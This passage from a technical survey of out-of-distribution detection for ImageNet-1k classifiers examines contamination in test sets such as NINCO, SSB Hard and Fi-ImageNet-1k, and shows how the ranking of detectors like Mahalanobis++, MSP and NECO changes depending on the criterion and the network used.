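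ImageNet-1k doesn't divide its classes at a consistent level of detail. It separates dogs by breed but puts several species of sea lion in one class. A new breed of dog is therefore a fairer test of out-of-distribution detection than a new species of seal, although a biologist would consider the seal far more distinct.

By default, Galil and colleagues' C-OOD keeps animals as unknown classes even if only an expert could tell them apart from known ones. The extreme case is the viceroy butterfly, which differs from the known monarch by a black line across the hind wing. Every classifier they studied labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. Users can exclude these classes, as well as man-made lookalikes such as cue balls and ping-pong balls.

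Donuts, by contrast, are easy for most people to tell from bagels without expert knowledge. The classifier may have relied on the ring shape because few other known classes have it, but accepting donuts is still a mistake. Users would want to know if a detector accepts 84% of them.

The result also depends on the network, not only on how close the class is. The ViT's detector accepted about 15% of Windsor chairs and the ConvNeXt's 97%, although ImageNet-1k has other kinds of chair that both could confuse them with. For long-tailed silverfish, an insect, the figures were 8% and 92%. A builder who removed every class that was too close for one network would also remove classes that another network handles well.

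Near siblings therefore seem fair as unknown classes when people can tell the two classes apart in the photographs and the known class's training images don't include the unknown class. Donuts very probably meet both conditions. Fur seals meet the first, at least for experts, but Bitterwolf and colleagues don't report whether any fur seals are among the "sea lion" training images.

A few such classes can noticeably change an average. The ViT's mean FPR@95 over NINCO's 64 classes is 27.5%, and leaving out the five hardest would lower it to about 22%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class, so that readers who consider fur seals an unreasonable test can exclude them and still see the results for other classes, such as donuts.

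## Errors found when test sets were checked image by image

A carefully chosen unknown class can still contain photographs of known objects, and counting them requires looking at the images. In 2023 Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the OOD test sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. They drew 400 random images from each set and searched each image for objects from the 1,000 known classes.

### Known objects in the OOD sets

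The table gives the share of images that showed a known object. The last column, from Rozumnyi and colleagues, gives the number of clean images left in each sample. SSB is the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

| Test set | Source of the images | Share with a known object | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Photographs of 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% | 153 |
| Species | iNaturalist photographs of organisms | 57.0% | 172 |
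| SSB Easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% | 151 |
| SSB Hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% | 208 |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% | 212 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% | 235 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | Classes from the 2010 ImageNet competition | 26.9% | 236 |
| Textures | Photographs of 47 patterns | 25.6% | 288 |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% | 309 |
| Textures, without four classes | As above | 20.0% | – |
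| OpenImage-O | Open Images, a large general collection | 4.9% | 368 |
| iNaturalist plants | Photographs of 110 plant species | 2.5% | 383 |

ImageNet-1K-OOD is a different dataset from ImageNet-OOD, which appeared later in 2023. Because the samples are small, the larger shares have a margin of error of about five percentage points, so Places and Species are effectively tied.

Known objects got into these sets in different ways. Places consists of scenes that its curators believed were not in ImageNet-1k, but these include cornfields and lagoons, and corn, seashores and lakeshores are known classes. Species consists of organisms that were not in the full ImageNet. This excluded organisms whose names matched an ImageNet class, but not those that belonged to a broader class. The biggest group in Species, the fungi, largely coincides with the known class "mushroom".

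Deleting classes can leave most of the errors in place, as it did in Textures. An earlier group had removed the patterns "bubbly", "honeycombed", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled", because bubbles, honeycombs, spider webs and spirals are known classes. This lowered the share of images with a known object only from 25.6% to 20.0%. Most of these images were in patterns such as "striped", whose names don't match any known class.

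OpenImage-O had far fewer errors, probably because human labellers had judged its images to be OOD before the set was published. The labellers still missed a known object in about one image in 20. The plant photographs had the fewest errors, presumably because ImageNet-1k has few plants and a close-up of a leaf or flower rarely shows much else.

### How far the shares depend on the criterion

The non-permissive criterion did not inflate these figures. Bitterwolf and colleagues left disputed and unclear images out of the count, so each share is ID / (ID + OOD), and any image they counted as ID is also ID under the permissive criterion.

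Places had the largest share of images left out, 27 images or 6.7% of its sample. Counting them all as OOD would lower the share with a known object only from 59.5% to about 55.5%, and counting them all as ID would raise it to about 62%.

The sizes of the cleaned samples suggest that more images were dropped than were originally counted. SSB Easy has 151 clean images, and 53.4% of the images with a clear verdict show a known object, so about 324 images must have received a clear verdict. The other 76 make up 19% of the 400-image sample, not 6.7%. The same calculation gives between 11% and 19% for SSB Hard, C-OOD, ImageNet-1K-OOD and 360OpenSetClasses. The released samples may have been cleaned more strictly than those in the original count. The conclusion holds either way, because even if every missing SSB Easy image were OOD, 43% of the sample would still show a known object.

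The any-object rule makes more of a difference. Under this rule, a picture of a table knife counts as contaminated if there is a plate beside it, but someone who applies the main-object rule would keep it. The shares include pictures like this, so they would be lower under the main-object rule, though the cornfields, mushrooms and zebras would still count as contaminated.

A perfect detector would accept all these objects, and standard scoring would count each one as a mistake. On Places, the detector would appear to get more than half of the images wrong.

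### Building NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the cleaning, because a program that reliably found known objects in difficult images would already have solved the problem the test set poses. For NINCO, they therefore inspected every image themselves, without crowd workers or student labellers.

They began with whole classes from existing collections, which they call base classes, and checked that each was unknown under the non-permissive criterion. Of the 64 classes, 38 came from Species and Places, the two most contaminated sets in the audit. Others came from collections of food photographs, nursing-home objects, and Flickr images.

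NINCO's classes were chosen to be varied and difficult. They aren't a random sample, because nobody has a list of everything a detector might encounter. An average over NINCO is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't estimate how often a detector will make mistakes in use.

The researchers then checked the images one at a time. Because few people can remember all 1,000 known classes, the researchers displayed the five that a vision transformer rated most likely for each image. They removed an image if an object from a known class was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell whether one was. They also removed images that didn't show the unknown class itself, such as the many iNaturalist photographs that show only an animal's tracks or remains. This left 5,879 images, or about 92 per class.

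If a small sock lies in the corner of a photograph and the inspector has forgotten that "sock" is a known class, the memory aid helps only if the vision transformer ranks "sock" among its top five classes. Any known objects still in NINCO are therefore likely to be ones that this network also overlooked. A better classifier may find them, and its detector will score lower as a result.

The inspectors trusted iNaturalist's species labels because experts had curated them. But a wrong label would matter most for close relatives of animals in the known classes, where an inspector would have trouble noticing the mistake.

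### Unknown objects in the validation set

The ID side of the test has the opposite problem, since some of ImageNet-1k's validation images show no known class. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues described Fi-ImageNet-1k, a test set they made from these images. They started from the 2,597 validation images to which the ReImageNet annotators had assigned no class. The annotators had marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain".

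For each image, the new annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, which could name one of the 1,000 classes or anything else;
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph and its caption;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the known classes that people often confuse with the original label, judging by how the ReImageNet annotators had corrected other images.

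One image labelled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The annotators had to compare it with the known classes on both lists before accepting it as OOD.

Two annotators who knew the full label set first independently labeled every image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To label an image OOD, they had to name the object and find no object from a known class anywhere in the picture. Labels on which both annotators agreed became final. A third annotator then joined them to discuss the remaining images, and any image on which the three couldn't agree was labeled ambiguous.

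| ReImageNet's mark | Images | OOD | Known class present | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| "Uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

The 197 images in the first row are the most surprising. Volkov and colleagues had told their annotators to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt, yet about two in five of the images the annotators confidently marked as showing no known class did show one.

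Part of the disagreement may come from different labelling rules. The ReImageNet annotators labelled only objects that stand out on first viewing, while Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for known objects anywhere in the image. Both verdicts could be correct for an image with a small sock in the background. These images had also passed ImageNet's original check for a known class, so they were more likely than most to contain one. The error rate for NINCO should be much lower, because its images come from classes already judged to be unknown. Still, the result is a reason not to treat it as final when a trained person finds no known object in an image.

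### What a specific name selects for

Rozumnyi and colleagues accept an image as OOD only if they can name the specific class of its object. This is a sensible precaution with lookalikes, because it is hard to be sure a snake is not a sidewinder without knowing what kind of snake it is. Naming the class also lets other people check the decision.

But the requirement is stricter than the definition of OOD, under which an image only has to show no known class. The ambiguous group includes corrupted images, images that contain no object, and images of objects that nobody could identify. Some of these surely show no known class, so Fi-ImageNet-1k, like NINCO, leaves out images that a detector would still receive in use.

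The remaining images show things that people, a search engine or GPT-5.4 can identify, but that are very similar to known classes. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images (54.7%) as "fine-grained", meaning that the object is closely related to the class in the original label, such as another breed of dog or a nearly identical instrument. This similarity is partly due to how ImageNet was built, since people had once judged that each image showed a known class.

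The 655 images cover 522 classes, so most classes have only one image. Fi-ImageNet-1k is therefore far more varied than NINCO, which has 64 classes, but it has too few images per class to give a meaningful error rate for each. The unknown images come from the same source as the known ones, so a detector can't rely on photographic style to tell them apart.

People can agree on the specific name of what an image shows and still disagree about whether a known class covers it. The "fine-grained" group includes species from the same genus as a known species. A Sumatran orangutan would qualify, and an annotator could reasonably certify it as OOD, although only the permissive criterion allows that. Anyone who wants to use Fi-ImageNet-1k under the non-permissive criterion should first compare the 358 fine-grained images with every keyword of the known classes they resemble.

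### Why the counts of unassigned images differ

Volkov and colleagues report 1,886 validation images with no valid class, 711 fewer than the 2,597 that Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed. Both teams are in the same Prague research group and worked from the same relabelling project.

They probably used different versions of the annotations. The dataset card for *ReImageNet* gives a third figure, 4.7% of the images, or about 2,350, and says that some annotations may still change. They may also have treated uncertain images differently. According to the card, an image has no valid class if the annotators were confident that it showed no known object, and a separate code marks images they were unsure about. By that definition, only the 474 images in the first row of the table would count. Unless well over a thousand labels changed between versions, the 1,886 must include many images the annotators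 were unsure about.

The review suggests a smaller problem than the figure of 1,886 images does. Only 655 images are certainly OOD, and another 980 might be. To accept 95% of all 50,000 validation images while correctly rejecting the 655, a detector must accept 96.3% of the others. If the ambiguous images are all OOD too and the detector also rejects them, it must accept 98.2% of the rest, compared with 98.7% for 1,886 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues exclude both groups from their own tests, which reduces the ID set to 48,365 images.

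### Contaminated sets in current use

Many researchers now test detectors with OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and code library. Zhang and colleagues selected five OOD sets for the ImageNet-1k tests in version 1.5. SSB Hard and NINCO form the near-OOD group, and iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O form the far-OOD group. Places appears only in the CIFAR tests. The ID set for ImageNet-1k contains 45,000 of the original validation images, so it can include images that show no known class.

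SSB Hard is the biggest concern. If the audit's 41.6% rate holds for the whole set, about 20,000 of its 49,000 images show a known object, which is more than three times the number of images in NINCO.

Contamination may also have affected how test sets were grouped into near and far. Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's classes too diverse to sort unknown classes this way by meaning, so they grouped the sets by how well detectors performed on them. But known objects make a set look harder, because accepting them counts as an error. SSB Hard's images resemble ImageNet-1k's partly because some show the same things.

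At least five detector papers from the first half of 2026 use all five OpenOOD sets: *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The paper on object co-occurrence describes NINCO as completely free of contamination and SSB Hard's classes as lying outside ImageNet-1k. SSB Hard's labels do lie outside ImageNet-1k, but many of its images do not.

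SSB Hard has a large effect on the average over the five sets. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the proposed method has an average FPR@95 of 39.2% with one network. Its FPR@95 on SSB Hard is 70.0%, which contributes 14 of those 39 points. Some of the 14 points are real mistakes, but many probably come from objects that the method was right to accept.

Other contaminated sets are also still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O and states that none of their categories overlap with the known ones, but the audit contradicts this for ImageNet-O. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists Places, Textures, ImageNet-O and SSB among the sets that researchers frequently use with ImageNet-1k, and also describes their contamination.

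Krumpl and his co-authors avoided the problem in their own dataset by controlling what was in front of the camera. They dropped grains, nuts, sweets and other small objects through an industrial sorting machine, one class at a time, and cleaned the machine between runs. They then checked the images for dust and other faults. The resulting dataset has more than three million images in 444 classes, with little risk of an unnoticed object in the background. It is good for testing a sorting machine, but it doesn't show how a detector for ImageNet-1k handles ordinary photographs.

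For the existing ImageNet tests, Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 clean images from their audit and recommend reporting results on them alongside the originals. The individual samples are small, and with only 151 images for SSB Easy, the margin of error on FPR@95 can reach eight percentage points either way. Rozumnyi and colleagues combine all eleven samples into one set, which is more precise but gives extra weight to the sets that were cleanest to begin with, because the plants and OpenImage-O supply 28% of its images. Cleaning SSB Hard in full would solve both problems but would require inspecting 49,000 images.

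## Which detectors rank highest under each criterion

The published comparisons on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k use image sets that differ in their classes, photographs and difficulty, as well as in their rule for what counts as OOD. The ideal test would instead score the same detectors twice on one collection of images, first counting the disputed images as OOD and then leaving them out.

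| Test set | What its makers tried to keep out | What else is different |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | Images in which labellers saw a known class | Photographs from Open Images, with more pictures of text and textures |
| NINCO | Any image that fits any keyword of a known class, even in the background | 64 classes, chosen partly for difficulty, more than half of them organisms |
| ImageNet-OOD | Classes that overlap a broad reading of a known class | 637 classes, no animals, photographs from ImageNet |
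| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Images that show a known class or an object nobody could name | 655 images that people once accepted as known classes, possibly including disputed ones |

If a detector does well in one row and badly in another, any of these differences could be the reason, but often it is that the researchers used different networks.

### Eleven scores on 26 networks

On NINCO, which follows the non-permissive criterion, the best result in 2023 came from a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K and scored by Mahalanobis distance. Bitterwolf and colleagues report a mean FPR@95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, compared with 51.9% for MSP. On the older test sets, ViM had been the best scoring method for the same ViT. Relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place on those sets to second on NINCO.

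The stricter criterion may have had little to do with this. Many images in the older sets show known objects, which are not OOD under either criterion. The older sets also contain more scenes and textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison on their cleaned samples of those sets. The results varied from set to set, but the overall conclusions resembled those on NINCO. This somewhat supports contamination as the cause, rather than NINCO's unusual mix of classes.

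Changing the network has a much larger effect. The table gives the mean FPR@95 on NINCO for four of the 26 networks, all pretrained except the ResNet-50. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits.

| Score | ViT | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 47.2% | 51.1% | 72.4% |
| MaxLogit | 37.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 74.3% |
| Energy with ReAct | 38.5% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 97.4% |
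| ViM | 32.6% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 49.6% | 62.8% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 42.4% | 53.8% | 69.5% |
| Relative cosine | 45.0% | 42.6% | 48.2% | 62.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance is the best score for the ViT but worse than MSP for the other three networks. Energy with ReAct is the best for the SwinV2, another transformer, but accepts nearly every out-of-distribution image with the ResNet-50. Across all 26 networks, Mahalanobis beat MSP on 15 and lost to it on 11, while relative Mahalanobis beat MSP on 22. Relative cosine ranked first most often, on ten networks, although its result on the ViT alone would give little reason to choose it.

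The ranking also depends on the measure, even when the images, labels and criterion are the same. For the ConvNeXt, Energy with ReAct ranks first by FPR@95, but ViM ranks first by AUROC, at 92.5%. Energy with ReAct has an AUROC of only 87.9%, the same as MSP.

An average also doesn't show which classes a detector improves on. On the ViT, MaxLogit beats MSP mainly on NINCO's easier classes, and the two are about equally bad on the hardest ones. The hard classes tend to be closely related to known ones, so MaxLogit helps least where people disagree about what a class name covers.

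Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as plain black or white rectangles, that any detector should reject. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images of one kind. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while cosine similarity accepted none. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, whereas the two cosine scores did so on only seven. Accepting such images is a serious fault in scores that otherwise do well on photographs, because a camera with its lens cap on could produce them.

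### Why the Mahalanobis distance suits some networks

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced the uneven results to the length of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution around the class average, and that this distribution has the same shape for every class. If this were true, the vectors within a class would all have nearly the same length, because random variations largely cancel out in a space of about 1,000 dimensions.

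In the ViT that did so well on NINCO, the vector lengths are roughly as expected. In a SwinV2 they vary widely within and between classes. Longer vectors get larger distances whether or not the image shows a known class, so an unknown image that produces a short vector passes as known. This also explains the black rectangles, since an image without variation tends to activate the network only weakly and so produce a short vector.

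Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its own length:

h′ = h / ‖h‖

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). The method then computes the class averages, the covariance matrix and the distances from the normalised vectors, and is otherwise unchanged. The relative version works the same way.

Normalising also made the classes more alike in spread. Müller and Hein's measure of how far each class's spread differs from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for the SwinV2 but stayed at 0.05 for the ViT, whose classes already had similar spreads. Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation improved the results significantly and consistently, and a large ConvNeXtV2 reached an FPR@95 of 18.4% on NINCO.

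Later results on Fi-ImageNet-1k fit the explanation well. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis distance's FPR@95 from 84.6% to 76.5% with a SwinV2 and from 79.7% to 70.7% with a ConvNeXt. With the ViT it barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.0%. Mahalanobis++ thus removes much of the disagreement between networks without changing the definition of OOD.

### Leads that disappear on ImageNet-OOD

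In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. They compared their test set with OpenImage-O for new-class detection and failure detection. The table gives the average AUROC. Max-Cosine resembles MaxLogit but ignores the length of the feature vector. ASH-B discards most of the features before computing the logits, and KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images.

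| Score | OpenImage-O, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

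ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's lead over MSP is 4.3 points on OpenImage-O and disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues write that the best detector improves on MSP by only 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD. That is MaxLogit's gain, and their table shows a larger one of 0.9 for Max-Cosine, which is still less than one point, as they argue. In a separate test with a single ResNet-50, a version of ODIN that leaves the input image unaltered gained 1.2 points over MSP on ImageNet-OOD and 3.4 on OpenImage-O.

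Mahalanobis came first on NINCO but scored low in the study by Yang and colleagues, which used no transformers or pretrained networks. The two studies agree when the networks are similar, since Mahalanobis also did badly on NINCO with a ResNet-50.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of the newer scores' lead over MSP to photographic style. Among the images on which the newer scores and MSP disagreed most, ViM tended to reject those that look like textures, and ASH-B those that look like text. OpenImage-O has more of both kinds than ImageNet-OOD, so these tendencies improve the detectors' results there.

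Style may not be the whole explanation. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists ODIN ahead of MSP on OpenImage-O, 90.1% to 89.2%, but behind it on NINCO, 83.3% to 86.3%. NINCO's photographs also come mostly from outside ImageNet, so a shared style can't account for the reversal. But NINCO is harder and its classes are closer to the known ones, so the newer scores may mainly be good at finding images that are easy to reject.

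This comparison also depends on the measure. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an FPR@95 of 35.2% for MSP and 37.3% for ODIN on OpenImage-O, so MSP is ahead even on the set where ODIN has the better AUROC. MSP's lead is much wider on NINCO, at 43.7% to ODIN's 60.0%.

### Renditions, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

Yang and colleagues ran three further tests to see whether the newer scores react to changed appearance rather than new classes. The first used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. A rendition can look as different from an ordinary ImageNet photograph as a picture of an unknown object does, so they needed a fair way to compare the two.

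Energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging renditions of known classes (ImageNet-R) than new classes (ImageNet-OOD), even when the images were equally far from ImageNet-1k. Each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1k image was measured using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. Each of the two datasets was then divided into 100 groups of images at similar distances, and each group's AUROC was calculated against ordinary ImageNet images. More distant groups were easier to detect.

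To measure the difference, they fitted a straight line through each set of groups and compared the intercepts. For Energy, the 95% confidence interval was 85.0% to 87.4% for ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% for ImageNet-OOD. The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD intervals also didn't overlap for ViM or ReAct, but they did for MSP.

Some of these renditions deserve a low score if the aim is to catch failures, because a ResNet-50 misclassifies many of them. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted only the images that the network labelled correctly. They set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images and checked how many correct answers it threw away:

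| Score | Ordinary ImageNet images | Renditions | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| MaxLogit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |

The four detectors discard similar shares of correct answers on ordinary images, but on renditions ViM discards two in three and MSP two in five. This difference matters if known classes should count as ID however they look. With ImageNet-R as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data, every detector has an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than chance. MSP is highest at 48.0%, while ViM has 35.9%.

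The second test uses a single photograph of an ostrich, a known class. MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all initially scored it higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still labeled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and the photograph's MSP score was still higher than those of 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images. But Energy now scored it higher than only 83.7% of them, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. One photograph is weak evidence, and it would be easy to find one that shows the effect especially well, but the result is in the same direction as that of the larger experiment.

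The third test used five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks had not been trained on any images, so the detectors should have had an AUROC of about 50%. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred images as OOD and accept noisy ones as ID. Results were similar with two other convolutional architectures, except for ViM on one of them.

The untrained networks show that image statistics alone can change a score, but these statistics don't explain the results for renditions. Untrained networks tended to accept ImageNet-R images as ID, whereas trained ones tended to reject them, so a trained ResNet-50's tendency to reject renditions such as paintings must come from training.

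### Where MaxLogit gains its points

The two ImageNet-OOD columns in the earlier table come as close as any published result to isolating the effect of how OOD is defined. They use the same images, networks and scores, and differ only in what counts as OOD. MaxLogit beats MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but trails it by 2.8 points at detecting failures, even though images from unknown classes count as OOD in both tests.

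Yang and colleagues found the cause by separating the known images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for new classes is a weighted average:

AUROC = a · AUROC(right, unknown) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong, unknown)

The first term compares correctly classified known images with unknown ones, and the second compares misclassified known images with unknown ones.

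| Which images should score higher | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified known images, against unknown ones | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified known images, against unknown ones | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified known images, against misclassified ones | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

If the classifier gets 76% of the known images right, the formula gives about 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for MaxLogit. Relative to MSP, MaxLogit loses half a point on the correctly classified images and gains 1.7 points on the misclassified ones. Its whole advantage therefore comes from giving higher scores to known images that the classifier gets wrong, and it is no better than MSP at telling an unknown object from a known one that the classifier recognises.

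In new-class detection this is an improvement and in failure detection it is harmful, so neither score is better in general.

Yang and colleagues used the original ImageNet labels to decide which predictions were wrong, but the ReImageNet annotators later corrected or supplemented many of those labels. Some images counted as misclassified must therefore have been classified correctly. MaxLogit is right under both definitions when it keeps one of these images, so new labels might reduce MSP's lead at detecting failures.

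### Twenty-one detectors on newer networks

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison, testing 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks and 15 test sets. They used the same networks and the same 48,365 known images throughout, which removes two of the differences that make older studies hard to compare. The table shows the best results for EVA02-L, their most accurate network. The cleaned samples are the 2,715 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues kept from eleven older test sets.

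| Test set | Lowest FPR@95 | Detector | Highest AUROC | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ | 98.8% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Cleaned samples | 12.2% | Mahalanobis++ | 97.4% | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ | 96.7% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO | 96.2% | NECO |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ | 84.2% | Relative Mahalanobis++ |

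NECO, the winner on ImageNet-OOD, is a score by Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The features of each class draw together around the class average, and the averages spread out until they are equally far apart. Ben Ammar and colleagues noticed that the average feature vector of unknown images also becomes nearly perpendicular to the class averages. NECO therefore measures how much of an image's feature vector lies in the main directions of the training features:

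s = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

P keeps only those main directions. If the first of two directions is the main one, the vector (4, 3) scores 4/5 = 0.8, and (1, 4) scores about 0.24. ViM starts from the part of the vector outside the main directions, so the two scores use closely related information.

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, NECO drops to 16th of the 21 detectors, with an FPR@95 of 71.8% against MSP's 70.5%. A possible reason is that more than half of its images show close relatives of known classes. Even if the average features of all unknown images are perpendicular to those of the known classes, a black-footed cat can still have features much like a lynx's. NECO's assumption is more likely to hold on ImageNet-OOD, which has no animals and excludes anything that a broad reading of a known class would cover. The rule for building the test set could well affect the ranking, but the two test sets also differ in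 their class mix, and the results can't separate the two effects.

With EVA02-L, the best detector's FPR@95 is almost four times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1k as on NINCO. Because Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder, the detectors' scores are also closer together. Thirteen of the 21 have an FPR@95 between 65.0% and 68.2%, and with only 655 images, the standard error of each is nearly two percentage points. Comparisons between detectors are somewhat more precise than this suggests because they use the same images, but the exact order of these thirteen still means little.

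AUROC separates the same detectors far more clearly. Mahalanobis++ and Energy differ by only two points on FPR@95, at 65.0% and 67.2%, yet their AUROCs are 83.8% and 68.9%. Both accept about two thirds of the unknown images at the required threshold, but Energy scores many of these higher than typical known images, while Mahalanobis++ scores them nearer the bottom of the accepted range. Someone who could tolerate rejecting more than 5% of known images would therefore benefit from Mahalanobis++.

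The Mahalanobis family does well on most other networks too. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended the Fi-ImageNet-1k test to 30 classifiers, and one of the family's four versions had the lowest FPR@95 on 24 of them. Relative Mahalanobis++ had the lowest rate on 18 of those 24. The plain version is still risky. With DINOv3-7B, a very large network, it accepted 93.0% of the unknown images, while relative Mahalanobis++ accepted 64.4%.

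The rankings of scores for CLIP also change between benchmarks. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes LogitGap, which subtracts the average of the next-highest logits from the highest one. On NINCO, its tuned version has an FPR@95 of 77.4%, three points worse than GL-MCM, the score that combines the whole image with its regions. On ImageNet-OOD, LogitGap's 75.4% is nearly four points better than GL-MCM's result. MaxLogit is five points better than CLIP's version of MSP on ImageNet-OOD, slightly worse on ImageNet-O, and practically tied with it on NINCO.

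### How large a lead has to be to survive a change of criterion

Even without a controlled test, one can work out how many disputed images it would take to reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A accepts a share a of the clearly OOD images and detector B a larger share b, so A is ahead. On disputed images, A accepts a larger share a′ and B a smaller share b′. If a permissive builder adds disputed images until they make up a share s of the OOD set, the two detectors tie when

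s = (b − a) / [(b − a) + (a′ − b′)]

A deliberately harsh assumption is that A accepts 50 percentage points more of the disputed images than B. This could happen if A were much better at recognising Sumatran orangutans as orangutans. The table applies this assumption to three leads, treating the averages over NINCO's classes as shares of images.

| Lead on FPR@95 | Size | Disputed share that cancels it |
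|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis over MSP, ViT, NINCO | 24.4 points | 33% |
| Relative cosine over MSP, ResNet-50, NINCO | 10.3 points | 17% |
| First over second place, DINOv3-7B, Fi-ImageNet-1k | 2.8 points | 5% |

In the audit of older test sets, the worst case was Places, where unclear images would have made up about 15% of the OOD images, and not all of those were disputes over names. A lead of 24 points would therefore hold under either criterion, and a lead of ten points probably would too. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the largest gap between first and second place for any of the eight main networks is only 2.8 points, and the 358 close relatives in that set could easily include enough disputed images to change the winner.

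Differences between networks are often large enough to hold across test sets. If each network is judged by the best of its 21 detectors, the ResNet-50 comes last on all three newer sets, 27 points behind the next-worst network on NINCO, 23 on ImageNet-OOD and seven on Fi-ImageNet-1k. EVA02-L comes first on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD and second on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The rest of the order is less reliable. DINOv3-7B, for example, ranks first on Fi-ImageNet-1k, third on NINCO and sixth on ImageNet-OOD.

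For a modern pretrained network, relative Mahalanobis++ is a sensible first choice for detecting new classes, however a builder interprets the class names. MSP is a better starting point for catching wrong answers, at least with the convolutional networks that Yang and colleagues tested. If two detectors score within a point or two of each other, the builder needs to test both on their own network and count the disputed images separately.

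## Unknown to the label set or unknown to the model

Most of the best detectors in the previous section use networks trained on much more than ImageNet-1k. The ViT that did best on NINCO, for example, was pretrained to recognize the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Fur seals are therefore in its training data but not in its label set.

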